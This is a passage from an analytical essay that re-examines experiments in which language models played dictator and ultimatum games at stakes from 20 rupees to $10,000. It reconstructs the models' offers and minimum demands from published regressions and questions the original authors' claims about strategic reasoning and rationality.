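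| Sonnet 4.5 | .500 | .500 | .200 | .350 | .500 |
| Kimi K1.5 | .254 | .470 | .309 | .448 | .248 |
| GPT-5.1 | .457 | .385 | .127 | .267 | .468 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .344 | .227 | .248 | .131 | .168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .063 | .207 | .196 | .127 | .160 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .055 | .144 | .117 | .005 | .020 |
| Opus 4.1 | .045 | .101 | .014 | .005 | .000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .001 | 0 | .000 | 0 | .000 |

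Human dictators tend to give a slightly smaller share when the sum is larger. None of the ten models lowered its share at every increase in the stakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human tendency. Its share fell by about half between the lowest and highest stakes, with two small rises in between.

GPT-4 gave close to half at every stake, as a dictator who wanted equal incomes would. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing, and the published test statistics suggest that only about seven of its 1,500 replies gave anything. A purely selfish dictator would do the same, and so would a model that followed the advice. Both models are consistent across stakes, but DeepSeek-R1's consistency is less informative, because a player who gives nothing at 20 rupees can't give a smaller share of 200,000.

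Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 replies at each of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, and exactly 20% in all 300 at 2,000. Its answers varied only at 20,000, where they averaged 35% with a standard error of .009. An even split between 150 answers of 20% and 150 of 50% would produce both figures, and no other mix of answers within that range would. Half of the prompts stated savings of 493 rupees and half stated none, so the model may have given one answer to each version. The published regressions on wealth can't confirm this because they cover only ultimatum offers.

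GPT-5.1's average share also dips at 2,000 rupees, from 46% at the lowest stake to 13%, then climbs back to 47%. (The model may be GPT-5, given the conflicting identifiers described earlier.) A dictator could have reasons for this pattern. Sharing 20 rupees costs little. But 2,000 rupees were about a month's income for the Indian villagers, and a poor person might want to keep most of that. A dictator with 200,000 rupees could give away half and still be rich.

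The spread of GPT-5.1's answers, though, doesn't look like a gradual change in how much it was willing to give. Suppose that it always gave either nothing or half, and that a fraction q of its replies gave half. The mean share would be q/2, and the standard error over 300 replies would be

½√(q(1 − q)/300).

At 20,000 rupees, the mean of .267 implies that q, the share of replies giving half, is 53.4%. The formula then gives a standard error of .014, which matches the published one. It also matches the published standard errors, to the precision published, at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, where q would be about 91%, 77% and 94%. At 2,000 rupees, the published standard error is slightly too small for every reply to have given either nothing or half, so some must have given an amount in between.

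GPT-5.1 therefore seems to have switched between an even split and following the advice, and the stake affected how often it did each. Its average of 27% at 20,000 rupees combines these two responses and is not a typical gift. A person who became less generous as the sum began to matter would more plausibly reduce their gift gradually, say from 40% to 30%, than alternate between half and nothing at the same stake. Some of the switching may depend on the stated wealth, as it may for Sonnet, so GPT-5.1 may not have answered the same prompt in both ways.

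Kimi K1.5's averages fit a similar mixture, with one rupee as the low answer. The proportion of even splits would be about 45%, 94%, 62%, 90% and 50% as the stake rises. The need for money might explain a single dip or peak, but it is hard to see why generosity should rise, fall, rise and fall again with successive tenfold increases in the stake.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's dictator results cast further doubt on Polachek and colleagues' suggestion that the model takes the value of the stakes into account. Multiplying the shares it gave by the stakes yields mean gifts of about 1, 29, 230, 100 and 4,000 rupees. It gave less than half as much out of 20,000 rupees as out of 2,000, but forty times as much out of 200,000 as out of 20,000.

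GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures are again incomplete. Polachek and colleagues lost 244 of its 1,500 dictator replies, 119 of them at 2,000 rupees.

### Offers compared with gifts

Comparing the two games tests consistency more strictly than either game alone, because a consistent player should never offer less in the ultimatum game than it would give as a dictator.

To see why, let v(s) be the value that a player places on a completed division in which the other person gets share s, counting both its own money and any concern for the other person. Let no deal be worth zero. A dictator picks the share with the highest v(s); call it d. An ultimatum proposer has to consider the chance of acceptance, p(s), and picks the share with the highest p(s)v(s). Take any share s smaller than d. The player values that division no more than the division at d, and a responder is no more likely to accept it. So

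p(s)v(s) ≤ p(d)v(d),

and offering less than d can't improve the result. The argument works at each stake separately, so it still holds if larger sums make the player greedier or the responder easier to satisfy. It does assume that the player cares only about who ends up with how much money, and that the two prompts are otherwise equivalent.

The next table shows the ultimatum share minus the dictator share for four models. A negative number means the model gave more when the other player could not refuse.

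| Model | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +.040 | +.058 | +.299 | +.151 | +.014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +.104 | +.119 | +.118 | +.238 | +.172 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −.115 | −.100 | +.200 | −.050 | −.150 |
| GPT-4 | −.323 | −.301 | −.176 | −.223 | −.292 |

GPT-5.1 passes the test at every stake, but the gap between its ultimatum offers and dictator gifts varies from about 1 percentage point to 30. Most of that variation comes from the gifts, which range over 34 points, while the offers vary little. The changing gap therefore shouldn't be read as a changing fear of refusal. A player who would give 13% anyway has to add much more to avoid refusal than one who would give almost half.

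A small gap is also poor evidence of strategic reasoning. At 200,000 rupees, GPT-5.1's average offers in the two games are less than two standard errors apart, and a model that answered "half" in both games would produce much the same result. The evidence that GPT-5.1 takes refusal into account comes mainly from 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, where it often keeps everything as a dictator but still offers more than 40% to a responder. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which offers a responder at least 10 percentage points more than it gives as a dictator at every stake.

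Opus 4.1's ultimatum offers fell by 29 percentage points between 200 and 2,000 rupees. As a dictator it gave 10% at the lower stake and 1% at the higher, so declining generosity could account for only about 9 of those points. The rest would have to come from a sudden change in its prediction of what responders would accept, or from the wording.

Polachek and colleagues classify GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as strategically sophisticated because they offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. They note one exception at 200,000 rupees, where GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 10% in the ultimatum game but gave 16% as dictator. "Yes" in their summary table marks the models that gave less as dictators, although the heading states the comparison backwards.

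The other five models mostly fail the test. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5 gave more as dictators at every stake. Sonnet 4.5 did so at every stake except 2,000 rupees. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so at four of the five stakes, although the difference at 20,000 rupees was less than half a percentage point.

### Why some models gave more when nobody could refuse

GPT-4's averages differ by 18 to 32 percentage points between the game in which the other player can retaliate and the one in which they can't. Something in the change of prompt affected it strongly, and in the opposite direction from the one strategy requires. GPT-4 therefore doesn't fit well with Polachek and colleagues' suggestion that these five models fail to distinguish the two games.

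The advice is a likely cause. In the ultimatum prompt it includes an argument that a small offer will work, while in the dictator prompt it is little more than a recommendation to be selfish. A model might follow the ultimatum advice but resist the dictator advice, and so offer little to a responder but give half to a receiver who cannot refuse.

This explanation fits the results for the ultimatum prompt with the extra sentence, which repeats the request to answer like a human. With that sentence and no stated wealth, GPT-4's fitted offer is about 46% at every stake, close to what it gave as a dictator. Kimi K1.5's average ultimatum offer rises to about 35%, the same as its average dictator gift over the five stakes, which removes the average difference that made it look unstrategic. Polachek and colleagues didn't add the sentence to the dictator prompt, where it might have raised gifts too,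 so the comparison is imperfect.

Some models may instead treat power over another person as a reason to be generous. People can think it fair to bargain hard with someone who can refuse the deal, but unfair to take most of the money from someone who has no say. A player with that view could give half as a dictator and offer 20% in the ultimatum game without contradicting itself. The proof above doesn't apply to such a player, because the value it places on a division depends on both the rules and the money. Running both games without any advice would help separate this explanation from the previous one. If the advice caused the reversal, the ultimatum offers should then rise to at least the level of the gifts.

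Neither explanation accounts for Sonnet 4.5's reversal at a single stake. Out of 200 rupees, it gave a receiver 100 and offered a responder 80, but out of 2,000, it gave a receiver 400 and offered a responder 800. Each prompt was worded the same way at both stakes. A player who felt bound to be generous to the powerless would have to lose that feeling at 2,000 rupees and regain it by 200,000.

### Other dictator experiments that varied the sum

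Most models split the money evenly when the prompt contains no advice to keep it. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from eight companies, giving each model ten neutral wordings of the task ten times each. The default sum was $10, but they also tried eight variations, including low and high whole numbers, special values and numbers with 10 or 20 decimal places.

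Most models typically split the money evenly, whatever the amount. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly departed from an even split. Gemini 2.0 Flash became much more generous with larger amounts, whereas people tend to become less generous, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with rupees. Because the amounts differed in format as well as size, Einwiller and colleagues can't attribute a model's response to size alone. Each model also converted its own free-form answer into figures, so an error in that step could look like a change in generosity.

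Changing the unit produced a clearer sign of a salience effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency and the amount was the same, so the stakes can't explain the difference in giving.

Some experiments varied the sum only slightly, for other purposes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used pots of $5 to $15 to test how emotion affects giving. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for patterns of internal activity that distinguish generous from selfish answers. With $100 to divide and no assigned personality, the model gave 46.4% on average. The researchers also used sums of $20, $70 and $128, but only in prompts that told the model to be generous or selfish. It gave more at all three sums when told to be generous.

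Zhang and colleagues used these extra sums to filter the models' internal features. They kept a feature only if it separated generous from selfish prompts in the same direction at every sum and across their other variations. They would therefore have discarded a feature that pointed towards generosity at $20 and towards selfishness at $128. Their method is suited to finding what stays the same across stakes. The largest sum is also only 6.4 times the smallest.

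*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) increased stakes by much larger factors of 10, 100 and 1,000, but not in its dictator game, which always used $100. In that game, GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 trials. Polachek and colleagues found that the same version of GPT-4o gave between 43% and 48% of the rupees, so even explicit advice to give the minimum barely changed how much it gave as a dictator.

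Wang and colleagues multiplied the stakes in two tasks. In one, the model divides 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, and the dollars each player gets per point change from round to round. To raise the stakes, they multiplied those dollar values and kept the number of points fixed, as Slonim and Roth did in their experiment with people. The other task is similar, but the model divides its points between two risky investments.

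The researchers used the critical cost efficiency index to measure how consistent each player's choices were. The index runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when a single set of preferences could explain all 25 choices. It doesn't measure generosity, so a player may become more or less generous at higher stakes and still score 1. If a player divides the money in the same proportions after every dollar value has grown by the same factor, its score stays the same.

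Only one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, became clearly less consistent as the stakes grew. Its consistency score for dividing points with another player was .994 at the original stakes, then .991, .968 and .935 at 10, 100 and 1,000 times those stakes. The drop from the original score was significant only at the two highest stakes. In the investment task its score fell further, from .980 to .802. Human averages in comparable sharing tasks run from .860 to .967, so Qwen's sharing choices were still fairly consistent by human standards. A change in how much the model valued its own money over the other player's can't explain the decline, because the index allows for any stable preference between the two.

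## Six models proposing how to divide $10 to $10,000

The rupee prompts told proposers that a small offer made sense, so the results don't show how a model would bargain without that advice. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave six models ultimatum game prompts with no advice and no request to answer like a person. The totals were $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person. The responder was either a person or another AI.

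A summary of the work from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), states that the models act more selfishly when the sums are larger. Four of the six models do so when we average over all the prompts, but the pattern mostly doesn't hold when we look at each kind of prompt separately.

### The prompts and the models

When the model plays for itself, the prompt gives it $10 to divide with another player, explains what happens if the other player accepts or declines, and asks how much it proposes and why. When the model advises a person, the prompt opens with "I need your help with an economic problem" and asks how much the person should propose. That opening may itself lead the model to draw on textbook economics, so a difference between playing and advising isn't necessarily due to whose money is at stake.

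A standing instruction required the models to give a rationale first, then the amounts to keep and to distribute. Araujo and Uhlig discarded incomplete replies and those in which the two amounts did not add up to the total. A reply that swapped the two amounts would still pass these checks.

The researchers used 16 prompts, one for each pairing of four stakes with four combinations of players. They first ran each prompt 100 times, then reduced this to 50 because the answers varied little. The number of usable proposals ranges from 779 for GPT-5 mini to 1,600 for Gemma, so the researchers evidently kept 100 repetitions for some models.

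The researchers could run all the models except GPT-5 mini on a consumer notebook. DeepSeek here means a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, not the much larger DeepSeek-R1 that divided rupees. The others were Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and two of Meta's Llama models, called small Llama (3 billion parameters) and large Llama (70 billion) below. The figures come from the version of the paper dated 30 January 2026.

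### Average offers

The table gives the mean share each model offered across all its replies, and how many percentage points that share changed for each tenfold increase in the stake.

| Model | Mean share offered | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 |
| Gemma | 23.2% | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek | 33.1% | −5.1 |
| Large Llama | 44.1% | −9.3 |
| Mistral | 62.3% | −5.5 |
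| Small Llama | 67.9% | −13.2 |

Two models offered well over half on average, which human proposers rarely do. As the stake grew, offers fell for four models, rose for Gemma and stayed about the same for GPT-5 mini.

The stake on its own accounts for 37% of the variation in small Llama's offers but at most 9% for any other model. Who was playing usually mattered more than the stake. In a regression that includes both factors, DeepSeek offered 27 points more to a person than to an AI, while a thousandfold larger stake lowered its offer by 14 points. Large Llama offered 72 points less when it was advising a person, while a thousandfold larger stake lowered its offer by 18 points.

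BFI also reports that the models typically offered more to people than to other AIs. In that regression, four of the six models did so, while Gemma offered people 24 points less and large Llama's offers hardly differed.

### Separating the four kinds of prompt

Araujo and Uhlig's fullest regression lets the stake have a different effect for each combination of players. Let a be the number of tenfold increases above $10, so it is 0 at $10 and 3 at $10,000. Let P be 1 when the model advises a person and 0 when it plays for itself, and let R be 1 when the responder is a person and 0 when it is an AI. The fitted share, in per cent, is

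b₀ + b₁a + b₂P + b₃R + b₄aP + b₅aR + b₆PR + b₇aPR.

For DeepSeek, b₀ is 54 and b₁ is −16. When DeepSeek plays for itself against an AI, P and R are zero, so the fitted share is 54 − 16a. That gives 54% of $10, 38% of $100, 22% of $1,000 and 6% of $10,000.

When DeepSeek advises a person against an AI, P is 1, so b₂ = −44 and b₄ = +16 are included. The fitted share becomes (54 − 44) + (−16 + 16)a, which is 10% at every stake because the stake terms cancel. Adding the coefficients in the same way gives a slope for each of the four kinds of prompt, in percentage points per tenfold increase in the stake.

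| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising, against an AI | Advising, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Gemma | −15.0 | +6.0 | +29.0 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | −1.1 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| Small Llama | −12.0 | +1.0 | −50.0 | −15.0 |
| Large Llama | +5.0 | −27.0 | −3.1 | +11.0 |
| Mistral | −3.1 | −7.1 | −5.4 | −5.3 |

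DeepSeek's overall slope of −5.1 comes almost entirely from the prompts in which it plays for itself against another AI. Gemma's slope of +5.7 is the average of a steep fall, a very steep rise and two smaller rises, so it doesn't describe how Gemma responded to any one kind of prompt. Only Mistral lowered its offers for all four kinds of prompt, and its answers to the same prompt also varied the most.

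### What the straight lines hide

Each slope describes a straight line fitted to offers at four stakes, but the offers often changed in jumps. The next table compares some of the fitted lines with offers that would produce them. Each cell goes in order from the $10 stake to the $10,000 stake.

| Model and prompt | Fitted shares (%) | Offers that would produce this line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for itself, against an AI | 54, 38, 22, 6 | 50, 50, 10, 10 |
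| Gemma, advising, against an AI | −1, 28, 57, 86 | 10, 10, 60, 90 |
| Large Llama, for itself, against an AI | 92, 97, 102, 107 | 90, 100, 100, no replies |
| Large Llama, for itself, against a person | 113, 86, 59, 32 | 90, 100, 100, 0 |
| Large Llama, advising, against an AI | 7.4, 4.3, 1.2, −1.9 | 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 |
| Large Llama, advising, against a person | 1, 12, 23, 34 | 10, 10, 0.1, 50 |

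The offers in the last column are reconstructed from the best-fitting lines, and other sets of offers could produce the same lines. The reconstruction is probably close to right, because Araujo and Uhlig report that most models gave nearly the same answer each time they received the same prompt, and the round numbers are consistent with the separate estimates of lost earnings discussed below.

On this reconstruction, DeepSeek's offers to another AI dropped suddenly, from half of $10 and $100 ($5 and $50) to a tenth of $1,000 and $10,000 ($100 and $1,000). When it advised a person playing against an AI, however, it recommended offering a tenth even of $10. A proposer who expected AIs to haggle over small sums but accept a tenth once it was worth $100 could justify the drop. To justify the advice as well, the proposer would have to expect AIs to insist on half of a small sum only when the proposer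 is also an AI.

Gemma's advice is stranger. It recommended that a person facing an AI offer $1 of $10, $10 of $100, $600 of $1,000 and $9,000 of $10,000. Gemma may sometimes have swapped the amount to offer with the amount to keep. The $9,000 offer would then really be $1,000, the same tenth that it recommended at $10 and $100, but a swap wouldn't explain the $600. If Gemma didn't make this mistake, the advice makes sense only if AIs demand a far larger share of large sums, and nothing in the prompt suggests that they do.

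Large Llama advised a person facing an AI to offer $1 at every stake. Its slope of −3.1 therefore comes entirely from offering a single unit of currency, as did almost all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's first decline in rupees. When the responder was a person, Large Llama recommended offers of $1, $10, $1 and $5,000 as the stake rose from $10 to $10,000. The last two are hard to reconcile, because a person who would accept $1 out of $1,000 would probably not need half of $10,000.

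Some fitted shares exceed 100% because the regression fits a straight line, which can go above 100% even though an offer cannot. For example, the best-fitting line through offers of 90%, 100% and 100% rises by 5 points at each step and passes 100% at the third. In a simpler regression that uses the same downward slope for every kind of prompt, the fitted offer for large Llama playing an AI for itself is 101.7% even at $10. Araujo and Uhlig interpret this to mean that the model gives away practically everything.

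The 107% at $10,000 is not based on any replies. Large Llama has 1,500 usable replies, 100 short of a full set, and its published mean and overall slope can be reproduced exactly by assuming that all the missing replies belong to that stake and that kind of prompt. The missing replies also affect the overall slope, because they leave the highest stake without the model's most generous kind of prompt. The slope would have been about −4 instead of −9.3 if the missing offers had been 100%, and about −11.5 if they had been zero, as the corresponding offers seem to have been when the responder was a person.

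Small Llama's slope of −50 has the same weakness. It is based on an offer of 100% at $10 and one of 50% at $100, and the published counts and averages imply that no usable replies to this kind of prompt remained at the two higher stakes. The line would predict an offer of −50% if extended to $10,000.

### Do larger sums make the models more rational?

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally move closer to the rational benchmark as the stakes rise. In this benchmark, the proposer keeps nearly everything, so offering a smaller share counts as more rational.

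Of the 24 slopes above, 14 are negative, eight are positive and two are zero. Several are tiny, including all four of GPT-5 mini's. So "generally" fairly describes a slight majority, but a third of the slopes go the other way, and in Gemma's steepest, the offer goes from near the benchmark to almost the whole amount.

The offers that did fall often remained far from the benchmark. When Mistral advised a person playing against another person, its fitted offer fell from 70% of $10 to 54% of $10,000, which still gives away more than half the money and so is far from maximising earnings. When small Llama played for itself against a person, it still offered about 84% of $10,000.

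When Large Llama played for itself, it seems to have offered a person all of $1,000, but nothing or next to nothing out of $10,000. Under the benchmark, a payoff-maximiser has no reason to make the first offer, and the results of the human experiments are a good reason to avoid the second. The model's recommendations of $1 came closest to the benchmark, but it also made them when $10 was at stake, so larger sums didn't make its recommendations more rational.

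A falling share is also weak evidence of rationality in general. A proposer who maximises average earnings should offer a smaller share of a larger sum only if responders will accept a smaller share, or if the offer is already the smallest possible amount. DeepSeek's jump when facing an AI might fit the first reason, but the model's own advice contradicts that explanation. Polachek and colleagues found a steady decline in only one of their ten models.

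### Three kinds of answer and the reasons for them

Araujo and Uhlig sort the offers into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, the model keeps as much as it can. In "human mode" it offers something like an even split. In "altruistic mode" it gives away considerably more than half. Large Llama showed all three. It advised offering an AI $1 and a person half of $10,000, and it gave away everything when it played on its own behalf against an AI.

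In many of their rationales, the models treat refusal as the main danger and recommend offering more to avoid it, often because they don't know the responder's needs or the minimum it would accept. Even "fairness" appears mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. In one reply, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and give $9 to an AI, to make a deal likely without leaving the person destitute. Mistral's rationale specified who would get each amount, so a mix-up between the two can't explain this particular offer.

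Most rationales in Spock mode start from how the responder will decide and work back to the offer. In one, GPT-5 mini wrote that offering 1% was best because a rational responder would accept anything above zero. Others include the caveat that people may refuse out of a sense of fairness.

Some rationales misuse game theory. They call the game zero-sum, although both players lose if the responder refuses the offer, or they recommend tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although this game has one round. Araujo and Uhlig also count it as a mistake to call a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. But any split can be a Nash equilibrium if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less. The generous split is ruled out by the stricter requirement that the responder would really carry out that refusal.

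The researchers warn that a rationale does not reliably show that "coherent optimization" produced the offer. They still say the rationales confirm that the altruistic offers are features of the models and not errors, which is a stronger claim than their warning allows. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (2026), Araujo and Uhlig's revised version from the National Bureau of Economic Research, goes further and says in its abstract that these offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

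The risk of rejection can justify generous offers only up to a point. A proposer who offers 90% keeps at most a tenth of the money, so an even split earns more on average unless the responder would refuse it more than four times out of five. A proposer who offers 100% gets nothing whether or not the responder accepts, so the risk of rejection can't justify that offer at all. It makes sense only for a proposer who wants the deal to go through for its own sake or wants the other player to have the money.

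### How much money the offers would lose

The January version also estimates how much of the available money each proposer gave up. If the responder's minimum acceptable share is m, the proposer does best by offering exactly m and keeping 1 − m. A proposer who offers s keeps 1 − s if s is at least m, and nothing otherwise. The forgone share is the difference between the best possible result and the actual one, divided by the best possible result.

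Araujo and Uhlig assume a human responder accepts no less than 25% of the money. A proposer who offers an even split therefore keeps 50% when it could have kept 75%, forgoing a third of what it could have earned. Offering 90% forgoes 87%, and offering 20% forgoes everything because the responder rejects it. When the responder is an AI, they use the average minimum that the same model gave when it played as responder.

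On these assumptions, large Llama loses 97% of the available money when it plays for itself against a person. When advising a person who faces another person, GPT-5 mini loses 92% and Gemma loses 100%. BFI attributes losses like these to models being trained to be nice or fair. That explanation fits large Llama's offers of 90% and 100%, but not its offer of nothing at $10,000, which counts as the same 100% loss as offering everything. GPT-5 mini and Gemma lose money because they offer too little. Their fitted offers for a person facing a person never exceed 7%, so the calculation treats nearly all of them as refused.

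Against other AIs, an offer that is too low by a fraction of a percentage point can count as losing everything. GPT-5 mini forgoes 96% when it advises a person facing an AI, although its fitted offers run from just under 2% down to about zero and its own average minimum was less than 1%. Large Llama's figure for the same kind of prompt is 50%, which looks like an error. The fitted lines for its offers and its own minimum are identical, both matching $1 at every stake, so by the stated formula its offers should succeed and forgo nothing. If a rounding error made two equal numbers look unequal at two of the four stakes, the average would be exactly 50%.

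The calculation also keeps the human minimum at 25% from $10 to $10,000, although the Indian villagers were less willing to refuse when more was at stake. It treats an offer of $1,000 out of $10,000 as certain to be refused, when a person might well accept it. This leaves out the best reason a proposer could have for offering a smaller share of a larger sum. The calculation also assumes that the proposer knows the minimum exactly, so offering more as a sensible precaution against a more demanding responder counts as waste.

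The revised abstract no longer mentions forgone payoffs, which the January version lists among its three main results.

### Whether training made the models generous

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the very generous offers come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Such training might make a model so polite that it bargains badly. This is a conjecture, because their experiment did not compare any model before and after that training.

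Training models to be helpful doesn't neatly explain the results either. When playing for itself, Large Llama gave an AI everything, but it told a person facing an AI to offer $1. Helpfulness training could produce both answers if the model protects a user's money but not its own. But that wouldn't explain why Mistral advised a user to give away more than half.

Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro at the same four stakes. Each model's average offer was between 30% and 47%, within the usual human range, and none showed the extreme modes. All five offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was a person. Larger stakes affected the models' offers in different ways. Gu reports 6,832 proposals, but ten repetitions of 16 prompts with five models would yield only 800, so the data must include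 further runs or variations.

Gu credits human-feedback training with moving the newer models towards human norms, so the same kind of training is supposed to explain both why some models gave away nearly everything and why others did not. Running these prompts on a model before and after feedback training would test both claims. Google and Meta have released versions of Gemma 3 and the small Llama without this training.

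## Minimum demands and other positions a player cannot take back

Whether it makes sense to offer a smaller share of a larger sum depends on what responders will refuse. Araujo and Uhlig also had each of their six models name the lowest share it would accept of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The answers are easier to judge once we know what a responder could gain by naming a minimum.

### What a fixed minimum can gain and lose

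Suppose a proposer intends to offer 20% and the responder insists on at least 30%. If the proposer learns of this minimum, believes it is final and raises the offer to meet it, the responder gets $3 of $10 instead of $2. If the proposer doesn't raise the offer, the deal fails and the responder gets nothing instead of $2. With $10,000 to divide, the responder could gain $1,000 or lose $2,000 by insisting on the minimum.

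If the proposer adapts with probability q, insisting earns 0.3qM on average and accepting earns 0.2M, so insisting earns more when q is above two thirds. M cancels, as it did for the proposer. A responder that wants the highest average payoff and expects the same q at both stakes should therefore insist on 30% of $10,000 if it would insist on 30% of $10.

A cautious responder should set a lower minimum share as the stake grows. One who is as cautious as the proposer in the first section, with the same $1,000 in savings, should insist on 30% of $10 only if q is above 67%, and on 30% of $10,000 only if q is above 79%. Resentment also lowers the minimum share at larger stakes if, as Slonim and Roth suggested, the satisfaction of punishing a stingy offer grows more slowly than the money it costs. *Ultimatum game* (2023), a theoretical paper on regret and fairness, also finds that in a version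 of the game with only two possible offers, multiplying every sum by the same factor strengthens the proposer's position.

A responder might raise its minimum for a larger stake if it expects proposers to give in more readily for fear of losing the deal, but this can work only if the proposer knows or can predict the minimum. A minimum that the proposer can neither see nor predict doesn't affect the offer and can only lead the responder to reject some offers. In that case, a responder that cares only about money should name the smallest possible amount, whatever the stake. One that also resents unfair splits may name more, but it has little reason to demand a larger share of a larger sum.

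### The minimums that six models named

The prompts describe the game from the responder's side and ask for the lowest acceptable share and the reason for it. They use the same four combinations of players as the proposer prompts. No proposer saw the minimums, and nothing in the prompts implies that one would.

| Model | Usable answers | Mean minimum | Change per tenfold increase (percentage points) |
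|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 795 | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| Large Llama | 1,400 | 10.0% | +2.7 |
| Gemma | 1,400 | 11.8% | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek | 710 | 16.5% | −6.6 |
| Small Llama | 597 | 36.3% | −4.9 |
| Mistral | 1,365 | 46.7% | +0.4 |

GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer at every stake, as a responder who cared only about money would. Mistral's minimum averages close to half the total at every stake, although its individual answers vary a lot. If it kept to that average, it would reject a typical human offer of 40%, giving up $4 when the total was $10 and $4,000 when it was $10,000.

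DeepSeek, Gemma and small Llama lowered their minimums as the stake grew, in line with the human results. The next table gives separate slopes for the four kinds of prompt, calculated from Araujo and Uhlig's coefficients in the same way as the slopes for offers.

| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising, against an AI | Advising, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
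| DeepSeek | −3.3 | −4.7 | no answers | −8.7 |
| Gemma | −1.0 | −2.7 | −3.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small Llama | −9.5 | one stake only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Large Llama | +16.9 | −3.1 | −3.1 | −2.8 |
| Mistral | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

DeepSeek's minimum, as a share of the total, falls as the stakes rise in all three kinds of prompt it answered. When it plays for itself against a person, the fitted minimum drops from 27% of $10 to 13% of $10,000, so the dollar amount rises from about $2.70 to $1,300. A responder who resents stingy offers but finds large sums harder to turn down could behave this way. Of the six models' patterns, this is the best candidate for a coherent response to the stakes.

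DeepSeek's demands don't fit its advice to proposers. It seems to have told people facing an AI to offer a tenth of the money at every stake, but when DeepSeek itself responds to a person's offer, its fitted minimum is above a tenth at every stake. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that a person who followed its advice against such a responder would lose 100% of the available money. The failed deal would cost the person $9 and the AI $1 at a stake of $10, and $9,000 and $1,000 at a stake of $10,000.

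The overall decline in Small Llama's minimum demand comes entirely from the prompts in which it plays for itself against an AI. In all the others, including those in which it advises a person, it demanded half, so a person who followed its advice would turn down $4,900 out of $10,000.

### From $1 to $500

Large Llama is the exception to the general pattern of falling or level minimums. When it plays for itself against another AI, its fitted minimum rises from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000. The fitted percentage is 2.4 + 16.9a, where a is again the number of tenfold increases above $10.

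The actual answers probably jumped instead of rising along this line. Let v₀ to v₃ be the minimums at the four stakes, from lowest to highest. With equal numbers of answers, the slope of the best-fitting line is

[3(v₃ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁)] / 10.

The line fitted to minimums of 10%, 1%, 50% and 50% has a slope of (120 + 49)/10, or 16.9, and starts at 2.4. Both figures match the published ones. The next table applies the same method to other prompts. As with the reconstructed offers, other answers could produce the same lines, but for large Llama the reconstructed answers also reproduce the published R² of .84, the proportion of the variation that the regression explains.

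| Model and prompt | Fitted minimums (%) | Answers that would produce this line (%) | The same answers in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Llama, for itself, against an AI | 2, 19, 36, 53 | 10, 1, 50, 50 | 1, 1, 500, 5,000 |
| Large Llama, for itself, against a person | 7, 4, 1, −2 | 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Large Llama, advising, against a person | 7, 4, 2, −1 | 10, 1, 0.1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 100 |
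| Gemma, for itself, against a person | 12, 9, 6, 4 | 10, 10, 10, 1 | 1, 10, 100, 100 |
| Gemma, advising, against an AI | 11, 7, 4, 0 | 10, 10, 1, 1 | 1, 10, 10, 100 |
| Gemma, advising, against a person | 35, 21, 6, −9 | 50, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 10, 100 |

Large Llama, playing against another AI, would accept $1 out of $100 but refuse $490 out of $1,000. Resentment at getting less than the proposer is a poor explanation for both answers, because the model would be giving up $490 to avoid falling $20 behind but not $1 to avoid falling $98 behind. The demand for half also can't be a bargaining tactic aimed at an ordinary proposer, who would never hear of it.

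Large Llama's demand for half is more likely to be a stock answer than an attempt to influence a copy of itself, which would be able to predict the demand. As a proposer, the model gave another AI nearly everything, so it had no need to demand half from a copy. It also dropped the demand when the proposer was a person, and would then accept $1 at every stake. The model may have two stock answers, the smallest whole-dollar amount and an even split, and something about the larger sums may make it switch from one to the other.

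With its other prompts, large Llama demands $1 at almost every stake. Like the one-unit offers in earlier sections, this demand becomes a smaller share as the stake grows, which produces the small negative slopes.

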